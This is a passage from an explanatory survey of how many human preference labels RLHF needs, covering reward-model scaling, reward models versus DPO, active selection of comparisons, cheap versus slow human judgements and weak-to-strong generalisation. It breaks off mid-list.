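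The minimum of 2,000 comparisons is not universal. The robot tasks of 2017 needed only 700 because their reward functions were simple formulas of distances, positions and speeds. Gao and colleagues also had internal results that contradicted their finding that large and small models reach the threshold at about the same point. Their gold model's judgements were always consistent, unlike those of the human raters who changed their minds within three days.

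### What ten times as many labels would buy

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the gain itself. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The argument assumes, for simplicity, that the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the learner has no information about the others, so it can do no better than pick the best one it has seen. That best answer improves slowly with more draws. The best of a million is only about one and a half times as far above average as the best of a thousand. The KL limit restricts the gain in a similar way, and the tighter limit determines the result. K should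 therefore grow with log M, because optimising less wastes labels and optimising more risks going past the peak.

Aouad and colleagues then tested the rule on real language models, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. The general shape held when they added random errors that reversed about a third of the labels.

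On this curve, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 brings the same improvement as going from 300,000 to about 85 million. At roughly a dollar for a quick label, 85 million comparisons would cost about $85 million. The exact number is very uncertain, because a curve in log M fits the smallest proxy almost equally well and gives 30 million comparisons, and both figures lie far outside the tested range. On either curve, each further improvement of the same size takes many times more comparisons than the last.

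The theory assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another. A good reward model makes such inferences, so the bound might not apply to it. Real reward models still followed the predicted curve in the experiments, which is some reassurance. However, the experiments used no human labels, and their errors were random, unlike the mistakes that real raters share. The experiments also either selected among answers that a fixed model had already written or gave the better-scoring ones more weight, rather than training a policy by reinforcement learning.

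The number of labels may also matter less than what they cover. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained reward models to recognise correct solutions to 11,000 mathematics questions. For the same total number of labelled solutions, the models did better with more questions than with more solutions to each. Performance rose almost linearly as the number of questions increased eightfold, but that range is too small to show whether the returns would last. Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so even their largest dataset covered only 1,000 prompts. Spreading the same number of labels over more prompts might have worked better. Correctness in mathematics is much more clear-cut than preference, though, so the advantage of variety could be different for human comparisons.

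A better reward model doesn't always improve the policy by as much. When Hou and colleagues trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts, the reward rose steadily, but scores on mathematics and programming tests improved quickly at first and then barely changed. With a fixed reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests shrank from 4.4 to 1.9 percentage points as the policy grew from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues had also found that larger policies gained less. On a test of general chat quality, a reward model with 9 billion parameters gave better results than one with 32 billion, perhaps because the larger one had fitted the noise in people's preferences.

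Those 200,000 prompts needed no new human labels because the reward model scored the responses. But adding more prompts can hurt performance. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an experiment in which performance dropped noticeably when the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%. The suggested explanation is that good prompts are scarce too.

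### Why checking takes fewer labels than producing

Because of these problems, a developer might prefer to skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. In effect, the policy's probabilities serve as the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula.

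In theory, training a policy directly on human comparisons should lose nothing compared with training a reward model first. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons and the starting model supplied, and the answers a policy generates during training add no new human judgements. In the doctoral thesis *Efficient Interactive Learning*, Swamy (2026) proves that the two methods lead to the same policy under idealised conditions, including perfect optimisation and the assumption that policies and reward models can represent exactly the same scoring functions.

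Training a reward model first usually works better than training the policy directly on the comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), which later became a chapter of the thesis, compares the two methods on a summarisation task. Both started with the same language model and the same comparisons, and both used the DPO training formula. In the two-stage version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each text, a reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new training pair. The two-stage version consistently did better when GPT-4o compared the results with summaries written by people. The reward model could also improve a policy already trained directly on the same comparisons, so direct training must have left some of their information unused.

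Swamy's explanation is that recognising a good answer is a simpler skill for a model to learn than producing one. Computer scientists call this difference a generation–verification gap. In a maze, for example, a reward function only has to specify where the goal is, while a policy has to specify how to reach it from every position.

A language model that writes one word at a time faces the same difficulty. If r(y) is the reward for a complete answer y, the value of choosing word a after the text s is

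Q(s, a) = log Σ exp(r(y)), summed over every complete answer y that begins with s followed by a

The reward function r fully determines Q, so Q contains no extra information about what people want. But Q can be far more complicated than r because it has to take account of every way the answer could continue, and neural networks tend to need more examples to learn complicated functions. Direct training has to learn something like Q from the comparisons, while the two-stage method uses them only to learn r and leaves the rest to computation. The two-stage method therefore uses more computing time to reduce the number of labels needed, which is worthwhile when labels are scarcer than computing time.

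The experiments support several parts of this account. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as full-sized ones, and making them larger than the policy did not visibly help. They also predicted unseen comparisons better than scores taken from a policy's own probabilities did. The results hardly changed when the researchers nearly tripled the number of prompts for which the policy wrote summaries, which is evidence against the competing explanation that the extra summaries simply make training easier.

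If the explanation is right, the two-stage method's advantage should disappear when checking a summary is as hard as writing one. The thesis tests this in two ways. For summaries of only two words, which leave little to plan, the two-stage method raised the win rate by about one percentage point at most. In the second test, the labels depended on how many words a summary shared, in order, with a hidden reference summary. A perfect checker would have to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. Here the reward model brought no improvement. Some improvement was still possible, since a second round of direct training raised the score slightly.

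These are good tests because the predictions could easily have failed, but they cover only one kind of task, with a language model as the judge. Swamy does not claim to have ruled out every other cause. The thesis also predicts a larger advantage on tasks that need longer planning, such as extended conversations or work by robots, which the experiments did not cover. People may find it hard to tell good results from bad on such tasks, and a reward model that learns easily from few labels will also easily learn the mistakes in them.

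## Choosing which judgements to ask for

If a hundred times as many labels bring only a modest improvement, a developer should choose carefully which labels to buy. In active learning, the model being trained helps determine which examples people label. The best-known rule, uncertainty sampling, selects the examples on which the model's predictions are least confident. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Lewis and Gale with introducing it in 1994.

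The savings can be modest. *TRACE* (2026) trained a classifier to identify what had gone wrong in records of people and AI systems working together. The classifier needed 300 labelled records with uncertainty sampling to match the accuracy it reached with 400 randomly selected ones.

With comparisons, a developer can waste labels in two ways. The outcome may be predictable, or the two answers may be so similar that the choice says almost nothing. A formula in the survey by Liu and colleagues covers both cases. For a reward model with a single feature it reduces to

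information = p(1 − p) × (difference in the feature)²

where p is the predicted probability that the rater will choose the first answer. Statisticians call this quantity Fisher information, and it measures how much the label should help to pin down the weight on that feature. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.0099 at 99%. With equal feature differences, a developer would need about 25 comparisons with a 99% favourite to learn as much as from one that could go either way. For two near-duplicates the other factor is tiny, so they teach little even though p is close to 50%.

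An ensemble's average prediction of 50% can also mean two different things. Suppose a developer trains 100 reward models on the same labels. If all of them give the first answer in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, another label will not help to tell which model is right. If half of them give it a 90% chance and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but a single label provides 0.53 bits of information about which half is right. The variance of the predictions is 0 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. Methods that use an ensemble can therefore select pairs with high variance, where further labels can resolve the disagreement, and skip pairs that all the models predict to be close.

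### Prompts, pairs and raters

A developer who wants a comparison has to choose a prompt, two answers to it, and a person to judge them. Most research concerns the choice of answers. The choice of prompts matters too, possibly a lot, since Hou and colleagues found that adding new questions helped more than adding solutions to existing ones.

The choice of rater has received less attention. Liu and colleagues describe a common approach that gives each rater a reliability β, which works like the multiplier for attention in Xing's equation. On a close pair, a rater with β = 1 therefore provides four times as much information as one with β = 0.5, so she is better value unless she charges more than four times as much. Most versions assume that a rater is equally reliable on every subject, which is obviously wrong for a doctor who judges both medical and legal answers. Liu and colleagues propose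 a method that chooses the conversation and the rater together and lets reliability vary with the type of question.

### Collecting labels while the model trains

The largest claimed savings come from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), which reached high performance with far fewer queries by using double Thompson sampling. This rule draws two reward functions at random from those that are still plausible given the labels so far, and picks the best answer according to each. A person chooses between the two answers when the functions favour different kinds, because agreement between the functions suggests that what makes an answer good is already fairly certain.

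In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported a larger experiment on Gemma, Google's family of open-weight language models, using a version with about 9 billion parameters. They compared four ways of running RLHF:

- Offline: collect all the comparisons on the starting model's answers, fit the reward model, then train the policy.
- Periodic: repeat that cycle at intervals, so that later comparisons cover the answers of a newer policy.
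- Online: update the reward model and the policy after every small batch of comparisons.
- Information-directed: do the same, but also choose which answers to compare.

Collecting labels online, while the model is training, keeps them relevant to its current behaviour, as it did for the agents trained to play Atari games in 2017. But language models trained online often improve for a while and then get worse, which researchers have called tanking.

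Their remedy was an "affirmative nudge", a small positive number ε added to every training signal. The policy learns by a variant of REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an answer more probable when its signal is positive and less probable when it is negative. With ε = 0.02, a signal of 0.10 becomes 0.12 and a signal of −0.10 becomes −0.08, so encouragement slightly outweighs discouragement. One plausible reason this helps is that lowering the probability of a bad answer does not determine what will replace it, and the replacement may be worse. Raising the probability of a good answer carries less of this risk.

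For the information-directed version, the researchers needed an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. Using 100 separate models with 9 billion parameters each was impractical, so they added 100 small ensemble members to a single large model. Each member consists of a fixed random network and a second network that learns from the labels. The random networks make the members' predictions differ at first, and training brings the predictions closer together where there is enough evidence. The ensemble adds well under 5% to the number of parameters.

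The system then handles prompts in batches of 64. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs. Every ensemble member predicts the outcome of every pair, and the system sends the rater the pair on which the predictions vary most. It uses the 64 resulting choices to update the reward model and the ensemble before starting the next batch.

One prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." A rater comparing the first pair can only say which wording she prefers, but with the second pair she can say which classification is right. Random selection would give her many pairs like the first, because a language model that answers the same question 16 times will often repeat itself.

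The information-directed version matched offline training on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. The online updates and the choice of pairs both contributed substantially to this tenfold reduction, so a developer who already collects labels online should expect a smaller reduction from adding the selection rule.

### From tenfold to a thousandfold

The researchers also projected that a million labels would do the work of a billion offline ones, a saving of 1,000 times. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the trained model beats a fixed baseline:

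w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels. The constant a is the number of labels at which the model matches the baseline, since w(a) = 0.5, and b measures how quickly the remaining losses shrink. Ten times as many labels cut the losses by about a fifth if b is 0.1, and by more than a third if b is 0.2.

The gain grows with n because the two methods have different values of b. Setting the two win rates equal gives the number of offline labels N that would match n information-directed ones, and the ratio between them is

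N/n = constant × n^(b₁/b₀ − 1)

where b₁ belongs to the information-directed method and b₀ to the offline one. If the two were equal, the saving would be the same at every budget. If b₁ is larger, the saving increases without limit. Going from a tenfold saving at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold saving at a million requires b₁ to be about 2.2 times b₀. With a ratio of 2, the same calculation gives a saving of 500 times, and with a ratio of 1.5 only about 70. The headline number therefore depends heavily on two exponents that the researchers estimated from much smaller budgets.

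The extrapolation is also very long, since the offline curve has to hold from 200,000 labels to a billion. Checking it would cost around a billion dollars at a dollar a label, so nobody is likely to do it. Under the formula, both methods approach a win rate of 100% with enough labels. But if offline training levelled off at 80%, say, no number of offline labels would match a method that did better than that, and the calculated saving would become infinite even if the better method hadn't improved. As with Aouad and colleagues' data, the answer depends heavily on which formula the researchers choose to extend.

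Even the tenfold saving was measured without human labels. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model, supplied the preference labels and also scored the results. This allowed a comparison of the four methods over hundreds of thousands of choices, but the model has one fixed set of preferences and, unlike human raters, doesn't tire. Because the same model was the judge, any quirk in its preferences counts as quality, so a method that learns those quirks sooner will look more efficient even if people don't share them. Google DeepMind has not published all the details needed to repeat the experiment. The result is strong evidence that offline training on simulated preferences wastes labels, but how much of the saving would remain with human raters is unknown.

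### What a guarantee can promise

Theorists have tried to work out how many labels a good selection rule needs. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) observe that a reward model doesn't need an exact score for every answer if it only has to pick the winner of each pair. Many older rules reduce uncertainty wherever it is largest. Suppose the estimated gap between the two answers is 2.0 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The first gap is more uncertain, but its range, 0.5 to 3.5, lies above zero, so the first answer in that pair is almost certainly better. The second gap ranges from −0.3 to 0.7, so the winner of that pair is still in doubt.

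Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm gives each pair a priority equal to the margin of error minus the size of the estimated gap. The priorities here are −0.5 and 0.3, so the algorithm shows the rater the second pair. As more labels come in, the margins shrink, and the algorithm stops asking about each pair once its winner is clear.

The worked example has d unrelated pairs, one with a small true gap ε and the rest with a true gap of 1. A rule based only on the margin of error keeps requesting labels for every pair until the hardest one is settled, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. The new rule soon stops requesting labels for the easy pairs and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first rule needs 10,000 labels and the new one needs 200.

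A second, more complicated algorithm comes with a general guarantee. The main term in the number of labels is proportional to

ρ* = the smallest achievable value of max [(uncertainty of the estimated gap)² / (true gap)²]

The maximum is over all pairs, and "achievable" means under the best division of the labels among them. A problem is hard if even the best division leaves some pair with a margin of error that is large compared with its gap. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any equally reliable method, and ρ* exceeds it by at most a constant factor. The factor is about 1.2 if no true gap is larger than 2, but about 19 if some gaps are as large as 5.

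The full guarantee is much less practical than this suggests, because the algorithm's warm-up phase grows with the square of the number of features. For a model with 4,096 features, the formula in the proof gives a warm-up of more than 20 billion labels. The proof also assumes that a weighted sum of the features describes people's preferences exactly and that no pair is a perfect tie.

It is also debatable whether a developer should try to get every pair right. Close pairs take the most labels to settle, and mistakes about them usually matter least. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should capture the relative quality of all the answers, not only which is best. Their argument has some merit once the policy's answers are all good and differ only slightly. A close vote may also hide a large difference that few raters noticed, as in Xing's account, but the algorithm's choice of a pair doesn't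 make raters pay more attention to it.

### A pair can be informative and still be a poor lesson

A developer may want the chosen pairs for something other than learning a reward function. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) built a system that chooses pairs for a reusable dataset, and used it to compare nine selection rules. For each prompt, 30 open-weight language models from 12 families wrote an answer. An ensemble similar to Google DeepMind's predicted each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that prediction. A selection rule then picked two answers, and a large language model judged them.

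Melikidze and colleagues then used each dataset to train two models. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters directly on the pairs by DPO and tested it on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. They also trained an ordinary reward model and measured how well it recognised good answers. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points for seven of the rules. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points in the first column of results and below 2 points in the second as noise.

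| How the rule picks two answers | Answers judged per prompt | Gain for the language model | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Reversed Thompson sampling: one likely good, one likely bad | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest gap that is still plausible | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
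| Best and worst after judging all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Always a large model's answer over a small one's | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Compared with training on random pairs, training on the most uncertain pairs produced a worse language model and a reward model that was about as good. Double Thompson sampling, which had worked well in 2024, did worse than random selection on both measures. It found good answers but often paired two strong ones, which gave DPO little contrast to learn from.

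Rules that selected pairs with a large difference in quality did far better. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave a better language model than 60,000 random pairs, which is the basis for the claim that one-sixth of the data is enough. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to perform as well as those trained on the original dataset.

This seems to contradict the principle that predictable comparisons teach little. For the language model, the explanation is probably that each pair is also a training example, so a clear contrast between a good answer and a bad one can be useful even if everybody knew in advance which would win. The last row of the table is stronger evidence of this. Pairing the answers of a 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter one, and assuming that the larger model's answer was better, gave the highest score without any judgements. This method's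 advantage came mostly from the chat test, and it largely disappeared when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two related training methods.

The reward model also benefited from large gaps, which is harder to explain in this way. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that clear differences give less noisy labels. Another possible reason, consistent with the Fisher information formula, is that answers of very different quality also tend to differ in more features. If the outcome is 90% certain but the feature difference is twice as large, the information is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, compared with 0.25 for a toss-up with the smaller difference.

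The two sets of results are compatible, since Google DeepMind's policy never learned directly from the chosen pairs, which only had to be informative for the reward model. But the advantage of uncertain pairs for reward models in the table is small, far short of a tenfold saving. The answers in the table's experiments came from a fixed pool of other models, and no public experiment has yet shown which of the differences between the setups explains the gap.

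Melikidze and colleagues needed fewer human judgements but spent more on computing, because their experiments generated answers from all 30 models for every prompt. A developer who pays $90 for a doctor's judgement would hardly notice the extra cost, but one who pays a dollar or less might be better off buying more judgements of randomly chosen answers.

### When random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable benefit from active selection when training was already online. The researchers trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by DPO on fresh answers, using AI judges in place of people. The active method first chose the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in reward, as calculated from the model's own probabilities. The comparison method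 used the same number of labels but chose pairs at random.

In the detailed comparison for one of the models, Qwen3-1.7B, active selection never had a statistically significant advantage, and it did worse with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Each round of choosing, labelling and training also took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern language model needs only a little steering, which its own varied answers already provide.

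This doesn't refute the Google DeepMind result. Oh and colleagues compared two online methods, so neither could gain from switching away from offline collection. Their selection rule used the policy's own probabilities instead of an ensemble. Like the best rules in the previous table, it favoured large gaps, but it could only choose among answers from a single model. Those probably differ much less in quality than answers from 30 models of different sizes.

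Active selection did help in one respect, by protecting the models' general ability, which fell in some runs with random pairs even as the model won more comparisons. When Gemma-2B was trained to be harmless, random selection lowered its average score on standard tests by 9.6 points with one judge, while active selection left it unchanged. The results of random selection also varied enormously between runs. The benefit of active selection was smaller for the stronger models. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method and no model above 7 billion parameters, so better selection rules or larger models could give different results.

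### Tests with human labels

Most of these experiments used a model as the rater, but Zhao and Jun tested their simpler algorithm on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They kept a small language model fixed and trained only the final layer of the reward model, requesting labels in batches of 50 and averaging the results over 50 runs. The reward model predicted unseen choices better with their algorithm than with random selection or four other methods. Methods based only on the margin of error improved quickly at first and then stalled, while ordinary uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up.

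They also used the reward models to choose the best of eight new answers. Two larger reward models, acting as judges, preferred the new rule's choices on average, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. People had judged every pair before the experiment began, and the algorithm only decided which of those judgements to reveal. In live use, raters would face a long run of close comparisons, which may make them slower or more careless than they were with the original mixture.

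Disagreement between raters is a further problem. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) points out that active learning often assumes every example has one true label. When raters' tastes are evenly split, a rule that selects uncertain predictions may keep choosing the same pair, although each new label only confirms that people differ. An ensemble should eventually converge on a prediction of 50% and stop selecting the pair, but only if it can represent the disagreement.

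*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares active and random selection on control tasks. In the main experiments, the labels always favoured the behaviour with the higher true reward. Even then, active selection did much worse than random selection on two of the twelve tasks, enough to make it look worse overall. All the algorithms tested had difficulty learning from the labels of a crowd of real people, probably because the crowd had several different preferences and the algorithms were designed to fit only one. The researchers intended their method for a single rater and left crowds to future work.

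## Mixing cheap judgements with expensive ones

Choosing better questions doesn't make each answer quicker to give, and some answers take hours. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who needs five hours to check the facts in a recorded lecture. A million such labels would take five million hours and cost about $155 million at $31 an hour, the average pay of an AI trainer. The same person could give an opinion after watching for 30 seconds, which would be enough to reject a lecture that is inaudible or off the subject, but not one that is well presented and full of mistakes.

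Evans and colleagues call the five-hour verdict a slow judgement, meaning one that a person reaches only after long thought, research or discussion. A fast judgement takes about 30 seconds or less. Developers usually want a system that predicts slow judgements, but with a fixed labelling budget they can buy hundreds of fast judgements for the price of a slow one.

Paul Christiano suggests using a series of label types, each taking more work than the last, with only a few examples of the most laborious. For lectures, the series might run from clicks, which take almost no effort, through 30-second opinions and ten-minute reviews to full fact-checks. The goal is always to predict the fact-check, and the other labels serve as side information. Like the cleaning robot with its proxies, the system has to learn when to trust these labels, which it can do from lectures that also have a fact-check.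 For example, a complaint that a lecture is off the subject will nearly always be right, but praise for its clarity may reveal little about its accuracy.

A simple calculation shows how much this could save. Suppose a developer wants to know the average accuracy score, out of 100, of a large collection of lectures. If the scores from fact-checks have a standard deviation of 20, then 100 fact-checks give the average with a standard error of 20/√100 = 2 points, and they take 500 hours. She could instead collect 30-second scores for 2,500 lectures, fact-check only 25 of those, and calculate

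estimated average = average fast score + average of (slow score − fast score) on the 25 lectures

Suppose the fast scores also have a standard deviation of 20, and the differences between slow and fast scores have a standard deviation of 10. The standard error is again about 2 points, but the work takes only 146 hours. The second term removes any constant error, so it doesn't matter if the fast scores are all 15 points too high.

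The saving depends on how well fast scores track slow ones. A standard deviation of 10 for the differences between them implies a correlation of about 0.88. If the correlation were only 0.5, the standard error would be about 4 points, no better than using the 25 fact-checks alone. Predicting each lecture's score is harder than estimating the average, because the system also has to learn which lectures have inaccurate fast scores.

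### Fermi problems and political claims

Evans and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the research organisation Ought, wanted to test this idea on real people. Existing datasets of film reviews or court verdicts didn't include the same person's first impression or record how long the judgement had taken, so the researchers designed two tasks.

In the first task, participants compared quantities by rough estimation, as the physicist Enrico Fermi famously did. One question was whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Another was whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the angle between the hands of a clock at 1:45, is below 15 million. Participants were not allowed to look anything up. In the second task, they judged whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true, and they could search the web. The correct answers came from Politifact, a fact-checking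 organisation.

Participants gave each answer as a probability between 0 and 1. On a Fermi question they had 15 seconds for a fast judgement, another 60 seconds to revise it into a medium one, and another 180 for the slow one. For Politifact statements the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Participants could stop early, so some "slow" judgements took no longer than fast ones.

The researchers first tried paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but struggled to design a payment scheme that discouraged both entering 50% every time and looking up the Fermi answers. They then used volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. The volunteers made 18,577 judgements on 2,379 Fermi questions and 7,974 judgements on 1,769 political statements. Half of the volunteers answered five questions or fewer.

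The algorithms had to predict a particular person's slow judgement on a particular question. To simulate a developer who buys mostly cheaper, faster judgements, Evans and colleagues hid some of the slow judgements during training. In the most severe version, only 3% of the answers in the training data included the slow judgement. For the test cases, they also removed the person's medium judgement and, four times out of five, her fast one, so the algorithms had to rely largely on other people's answers.

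Several of the algorithms used collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film recommendations, which predicts a person's rating from the ratings of similar people. One version used nearest neighbours, another used a matrix method called singular value decomposition (SVD), and two used neural networks. Hierarchical regression instead pooled everybody's judgements of a question and estimated how they changed with time. The table gives the mean squared error of the predictions, so lower is better.

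| Method | Politifact, all slow labels | Politifact, 3% of slow labels | Fermi, all slow labels | Fermi, 3% of slow labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical regression | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| SVD | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.134 |
| Neural network | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Neural network, linear change over time | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.141 |
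| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |

With 3% of the slow labels, the best methods kept about two-thirds of their advantage over always predicting 50%. This is only weak support for relying on fast labels, because the advantage was small to begin with, especially for Politifact. Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset had serious limitations and was unlikely to be a good test of the idea.

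One problem was that fast and slow judgements were too similar. Slow judgements were more accurate on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped, so replacing them with fast ones lost little accuracy. People had at most eight minutes in total to judge each statement, far less than five hours of fact-checking.

Collaborative filtering also needs people to differ in consistent ways, for example by being good at science and bad at sport. The researchers had too few answers from each person to tell such differences from noise. They couldn't even rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were all equally accurate.

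The algorithms also made almost no use of the content of the questions. Hierarchical regression, one of the two best methods, did not use the wording at all. Evans and colleagues tried adding language models, but each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, which was too few to train them. They also tested an artificial method that was given the true answers and predicted the average probability people gave to true statements or to false ones, depending on the answer. It scored 0.112 on Politifact, better than any real algorithm, so a model that used the meaning of the statements could have done better.

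They recommended that a future attempt use tasks that need more research and in which each extra bit of work improves the answer slightly. They also suggested collecting far more questions, perhaps millions, mostly with fast judgements. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes the project as a first step towards distilling human judgement in iterated amplification, where a fast model has to reproduce the result of a long process.

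### Strong learners with weak teachers

Reading the questions has mostly stopped being a problem since 2018, because developers now start with language models that can already read. Such a model may also already contain much of the information that a slow judgement would provide. If so, the labels only have to draw out that information, which researchers call elicitation, and poor labels might be good enough for that.

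In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested how good cheap judgements need to be. They were thinking of a future in which people have to supervise systems whose work they can't reliably judge, such as a million lines of complicated code. In their experiments, a small language model stood in for the human supervisor. The researchers trained it on correct answers and had it label new examples, on which it made many mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers to see what it could do with good supervision.

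Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak supervisor's accuracy)

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is zero if the student only matches its supervisor. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the model trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%.

The students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size. The third task, predicting people's choices between ChatGPT answers, was the closest to RLHF. On that task, students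 usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that, without improvements, RLHF would work poorly for systems much more capable than their human raters.

A student can outperform its supervisor because some of the supervisor's mistakes are hard to imitate. If the small model misreads sentences haphazardly, the task itself is easier for the large model to learn than the errors are. But with unlimited weak labels and enough training, the large model would learn the errors too, and the PGR would fall to zero. Burns and colleagues saw early signs of this when the supervisor was much smaller than the student. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell within its first pass through the labels.

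Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points for the ChatGPT comparisons and 15 for the language tasks. Finding that moment takes correct labels, so Burns and colleagues regarded stopping there as cheating. A developer who can afford a few hundred expensive labels could legitimately use them to decide when to stop training on the cheap ones.

Another method rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. Training a chain of models, each a little larger than its supervisor, helped with chess but not with the ChatGPT comparisons.

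Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiments may be too easy. The large models had learned from text written by people who could do these tasks well, but nobody has written text that shows superhuman performance. A future system may also have read so much human writing that it is very good at predicting what a person would say, so it may copy human errors more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's errors. That would be a serious problem for RLHF, because raters often make the same mistakes.

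Later research has mostly looked for ways to avoid the bad labels. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that some weak labels harm the student. They trained a classifier to recognise questions the strong model could already answer, and used the strong model's own answers for those instead. Their method beat the alternatives they tested on three benchmarks. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and concludes that the supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student should not train on the supervisor's labels for too long. *Trust Functions* (2026) treats the problem as finding out which weak labels are correct, and still describes a persistent gap between students trained on weak labels and models trained on true labels.

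### The most accurate cheap source may not be the best

A developer often has several cheap sources to choose from, such as crowd workers, simple rules and different language models. Picking the most accurate one seems sensible, but Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that it can be the wrong choice. They analyse linear learners, which include models that keep their features fixed and adjust only the final layer. In the simplest case, the learner can reproduce some patterns in the labels and ignores the rest. Its error is then

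student's error = error it would make with correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error that it can reproduce

Suppose one group of raters makes many random mistakes, and another makes fewer mistakes but consistently favours long answers. A reward model can easily learn to favour length, so the second group's labels could produce a worse reward model even though they are more accurate. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

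Unlabelled data can't show which source is better. Li and Cai construct two cases in which each supervisor's labels stay the same and only the true labels differ. In one case, the best training mixture gives the first supervisor a weight of 5/8 and the second 3/8, and in the other these weights are reversed. A developer can't tell which case she is in by studying the supervisors' labels or by training students on them.

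A modest number of correct labels can be enough to choose the best mixture of supervisors. With m supervisors, the developer has to estimate at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however many features the student has. With five cheap sources, there are at most four unknowns, even for a student with 4,096 features. Expensive labels may therefore be more useful for deciding which cheap labels to trust than for training the student directly. The theory doesn't cover training that adjusts a whole neural network, where the effects of different supervisors no longer simply add up.

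### How to divide a labelling budget

Burns and colleagues gave their students only weak labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, asked what a developer should do if she can buy both weak and correct labels. They used several of the same language tasks, turned into yes-or-no questions, and set imaginary prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a weak one. The weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. The student trained on the weak labels first and then on the correct ones.

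The best way to divide the money depended on the size of the budget. Averaged over five tasks, the results fell into three ranges, which Mallen and Belrose call regimes:

- Quantity-dominant, up to $64: buy only weak labels.
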